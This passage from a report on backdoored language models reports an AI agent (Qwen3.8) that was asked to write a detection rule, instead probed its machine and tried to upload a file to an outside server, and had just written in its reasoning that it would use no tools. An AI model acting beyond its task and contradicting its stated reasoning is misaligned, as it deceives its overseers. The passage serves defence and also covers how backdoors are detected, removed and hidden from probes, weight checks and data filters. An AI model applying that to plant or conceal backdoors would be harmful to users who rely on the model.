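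$$s(x)=(h_+-h_-)\cdot h(x)$$

A high score means the activations for $x$ point in the direction of the "yes" text. The pair contains neither the trigger nor an example of the payload, but this kind of probe still distinguished backdoor-triggering inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggering input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

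This is an impressive result on a balanced test, but triggers are rare in real use. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and one request in 100,000 contains the trigger. Ten million requests would produce 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. The probe would be useful for choosing requests to examine more closely or for blocking a few especially risky actions, but stopping every flagged request would annoy many users.

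This experiment used the sleeper agents that Anthropic had trained itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the signal may be absent in other model families, or in backdoors trained to defeat a known probe. Researchers have already built backdoors with a related aim. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes training a model so that its activations on poisoned inputs match those of a clean model.

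#### Detection and control

A direction that can be used to detect the trigger does not necessarily switch the backdoor on or off. Suppose the trigger changes two numbers inside the model, the first by 1 and the second by 10, and the backdoor depends only on the first. A probe can detect the trigger perfectly from the second number, but resetting that number, a form of steering, will not stop the payload.

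*LLM Forensics* (2026) found this gap in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, suppressed the switch, and adding certain features sometimes caused it without the trigger. The models thus had separate features for recognising the trigger, passing the signal on and keeping track of the new language.

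In a November 2026 study of 16 backdoored models, steering along a probe's direction did no better than steering along random directions. This comparison matters because steering hard enough in almost any direction disrupts a model's output, which may remove the payload too.

### Inspecting the weights

The simplest check on a downloaded model is to compare its cryptographic fingerprint with the one the original developer published, since any edit changes the fingerprint. This check cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the original, and it is useless for models that people have modified on purpose, such as the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face.

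For a modified model, a defender with the original weights $W$ can examine what changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this approach in WeightWatch, which looks for behaviours added in fine-tuning without needing any of the training data. The difference between the two sets of weights can be broken down into simple parts:

$$W'-W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part of the breakdown responds to activations along the direction $v_i$ and pushes the layer's output along $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. If someone planted a backdoor with the rank-1 correction $b\,a^{\top}$, there is only one part, with $v_1$ along $a$ and $u_1$ along $b$. The defender can then watch for inputs that produce unusually large activations along $v_1$, even without knowing the trigger.

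Real fine-tuning changes many things at once, so the defender has to decide which of the strongest changes are legitimate. If the pretraining data was poisoned, the defender also has no clean original model to subtract.

Microsoft reported in November 2026 that frontier AI agents can identify anomalous edits like those made by Lazarus, its method for planting a command with fewer than ten neurons. Such edits are recognisable because the output weights of each edited neuron must favour one token of the payload. An agent that can run code on the weights could rank neurons by how strongly they favour a single token, then check whether the tokens favoured by the top neurons form a command.

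An agent that succeeds with these edits might still fail to find a backdoor planted by ordinary training, which usually spreads small changes over many layers. An attacker could also hide an edit by spreading it over more neurons, though this would make the method somewhat more complicated.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A defender who only wants a safe model may not need to find the trigger. One approach is to search for a harmful change in the activations instead of a string of tokens, and to train the model to resist it:

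$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\,y_{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

The inner search looks for the change $\delta$ to the model's activations, of size at most $\epsilon$, that makes a safe answer least likely. The outer step trains the model to give the safe answer despite that change. Activations vary continuously, so the inner search is much easier than a search over tokens. If the trigger works by causing a similar change, the training should also weaken the backdoor. One version, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested.

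Another approach is to remove neurons. Fine-pruning removes those that are inactive on clean inputs, whereas *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) targets those critical to the backdoor. The paper compared the model's internal representations of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and found that adding the trigger made them resemble the representations of harmless requests.

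Words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and the position of the trigger hardly mattered. Both findings help the defender, because a search does not have to recover the exact trigger. But Souly and colleagues planted some backdoors that near-copies of the trigger rarely activated.

Li and colleagues tested seven defences in BackdoorLLM and concluded that they were largely ineffective at detecting or removing backdoors, especially jailbreaks. A jailbreak may be harder to remove than a fixed refusal because the model can already answer the harmful request. The backdoor only has to suppress the model's refusal, and there may be many ways to do that.

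The attack success rate can also make a good defence look bad. Completely removing Mistral-7B's backdoor would only lower the rate from 89% to 83%, which is the original model's rate. A fair test has to compare the repaired model with the original one.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid all these problems by removing the poison before training, even with an imperfect filter. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents but not with 100, so removing 60% of the 250 would have stopped it. The filter can also discard much more clean text than poison. Their largest corpus was as big as about 155 million poisoned documents, so a filter that wrongly discarded 0.1% of the clean text would have removed the equivalent of about 155,000 documents, with almost no effect on the developer.

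But an attacker who knows about the filter can write more poisoned documents. If the filter catches a share $c$ of them, the attacker needs to write $250/(1-c)$ to get 250 through. That means 2,500 documents for a filter that catches 90%, and 25,000 for one that catches 99%. Many developers publish their filtering methods, so the attacker can also study which documents pass.

Most filters look for something suspicious in each document, such as an odd string, a harmful answer or poor writing. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that the learned response need not appear in the corpus at all. They chose a secret prompt $p_s$ and a secret response $y_s$, and looked for other texts $z$ that would teach the model to connect the two. As in the attack by Kurita and colleagues on text classifiers, the method relies on the product of two gradients:

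$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(y_s\mid p_s)$$

Training on $z$ makes the secret response more likely if the product is positive. Kurita and colleagues adjusted the weights, and Bouaziz and colleagues adjusted the text.

Researchers trained language models from scratch with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, and the models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt without doing worse on standard tests. A search of the corpus for the prompt or the response would have found neither.

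The work was meant to help the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it. The owner checks whether the tokens of the secret response rank higher among the model's predictions than they would by chance. This test gave a p-value below $10^{-55}$, but a token can rank high without being the model's first choice, so the result is weaker than a backdoor that reliably produces a payload. Text optimised in this way also tends to read as nonsense, so a quality filter might remove it without anyone knowing what it was for.

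Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer in German using lists of numbers that looked like ordinary data. Reading such data will not reveal the poison, so a developer who wants to catch it has to check where the data came from.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can find certain backdoors. Its two constructions rest on different assumptions and hide the backdoor from different defenders.

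The first uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker takes a classifier $f$ and builds a new one that reads part of each input as a message $m$ and another part as a signature $s$:

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}y_b & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

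The attacker can slightly change any input so that it carries a valid signature, which works as the trigger. To find even one input on which $\tilde f$ and $f$ disagree, a defender would have to forge a signature. Formally, for every efficient test $D$ that only queries the model,

$$\Big|\Pr\big[D^{\tilde f}=1\big]-\Pr\big[D^{f}=1\big]\Big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where $D^{f}=1$ means that the test declares $f$ backdoored, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length $n$. The theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which most cryptographers believe.

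It applies only to defenders who cannot see inside the model. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that verifies signatures, even if they could not produce a valid signature themselves.

The second construction fools defenders who can see the weights and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Moving an input along the secret direction changes its classification. To tell the two distributions apart, a defender would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids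 of points in many dimensions).

If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a general method that detects every possible backdoor in every model. It does not show that deployed language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that the backdoors in the experiments described so far are undetectable. The second construction does not apply directly to language models, because developers train all of a language model's layers. Both constructions require the attacker to control how the model is built, and nobody has shown that poisoned web pages could produce either one.

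Draguns and colleagues brought part of the idea to language models in 2024 by building cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network these models use. They designed the backdoor so that a defender could not trigger it even with full access to the weights. Preventing a defender from triggering a backdoor achieves less than hiding its existence.

Even an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues described ways to remove backdoors without detecting them, for tasks with a sufficiently simple mathematical structure. A backdoor that no test can find beforehand may also become visible when someone uses it, if the payload is an action that appears in a log.

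### The Qwen upload attempt

A logged action can be just as hard to interpret. In a case from October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on security tasks. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

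Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that Qwen3.8 was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. It instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud, but failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection.

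Cohere saw behaviour like this, which resembles a backdoor that steals data, in fewer than one call in 100,000. When it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Cohere therefore gave the model the beginning of the model's own earlier command hundreds of times and let it write the rest. The security company Check Point describes its own similar test in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026) gives the results in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*.

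| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere, re-run | The original task | A correct detection rule |
| Cohere, first continuation | The start of its own command | 23% to 36% of continuations used the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys |
| Cohere, second continuation | The same, plus an option that saves a download | 92% contained a web address, up from 4%; 23% contained a host on Cohere's watchlist, up from 0.5% |
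| Check Point | The upload command up to the destination | 52 different hosts in 64 replays, some of them invalid |

Check Point's result is evidence against a backdoor that always sends data to one fixed server. Check Point also found that swapping the order of two tools in an earlier step changed how often the model went on to write a network command. But as Wes points out, these replays begin after the model has started a tool call, so they test how it finishes a network command and don't measure how often it starts one that nobody asked for.

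KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) lists further objections. Cohere had published only one full record of the behaviour, and that record ended before it showed the result of the upload. Cohere had not tested other companies' models in the same way. The storage location in Beijing did not exist when the news site VentureBeat looked for it, though it may have existed earlier. Cohere also sells its own models to governments and stands to gain if they distrust Chinese ones.

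The reported upload attempt was most likely a behaviour left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in sandboxes connected to its own cloud, where uploading files was a normal step, the model may occasionally do the same elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang had seen his company's models pick up odd behaviours in training. One sceptic who read the records found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

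Later tests narrowed down the behaviour but did not establish its origin. The security company Zenity found the Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 continuations by Qwen3.8-27B, and in none by two Qwen3.6 models. Something in the newer models' training had changed, either by accident or as a deliberate addition. In another experiment, researchers found neurons behind a related habit of contacting an Alibaba server after a web page refused access. Switching these neurons off as the model wrote the address stopped the requests completely, while switching them off during its reasoning made little difference. This located the mechanism but could not show how it got there, because accidental and deliberate mechanisms look the same in the weights.

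A backdoor requires a trigger that somebody chose. Nobody found a condition that reliably made Qwen start an upload, but a trigger can be almost anything, so the failed search is only weak evidence that none exists. Even finding a trigger would not have proved that somebody chose it, because models can also acquire triggers by accident. The best evidence would be Alibaba's training data and records, which outsiders do not have.

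### Limits on an agent's permissions

A company that uses such a model can protect itself before anyone can explain the model's behavior, as Cohere did when its sandbox stopped the upload. KIberblick recommends that agents be able to reach only the network addresses their task requires, and that test systems hold no real passwords or keys. It also recommends logging every tool call, including blocked ones, since Cohere noticed the attempt only because it had logged a blocked call. The model's written reasoning cannot replace this log, because in this case the model wrote the opposite of what it then did.

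Permission limits work best against payloads that need an unusual action. A coding agent must be able to change code, so limiting its network access will not stop it from adding a security flaw. Permission limits also don't prevent slanted or harmful answers, which require only the ability to write text.
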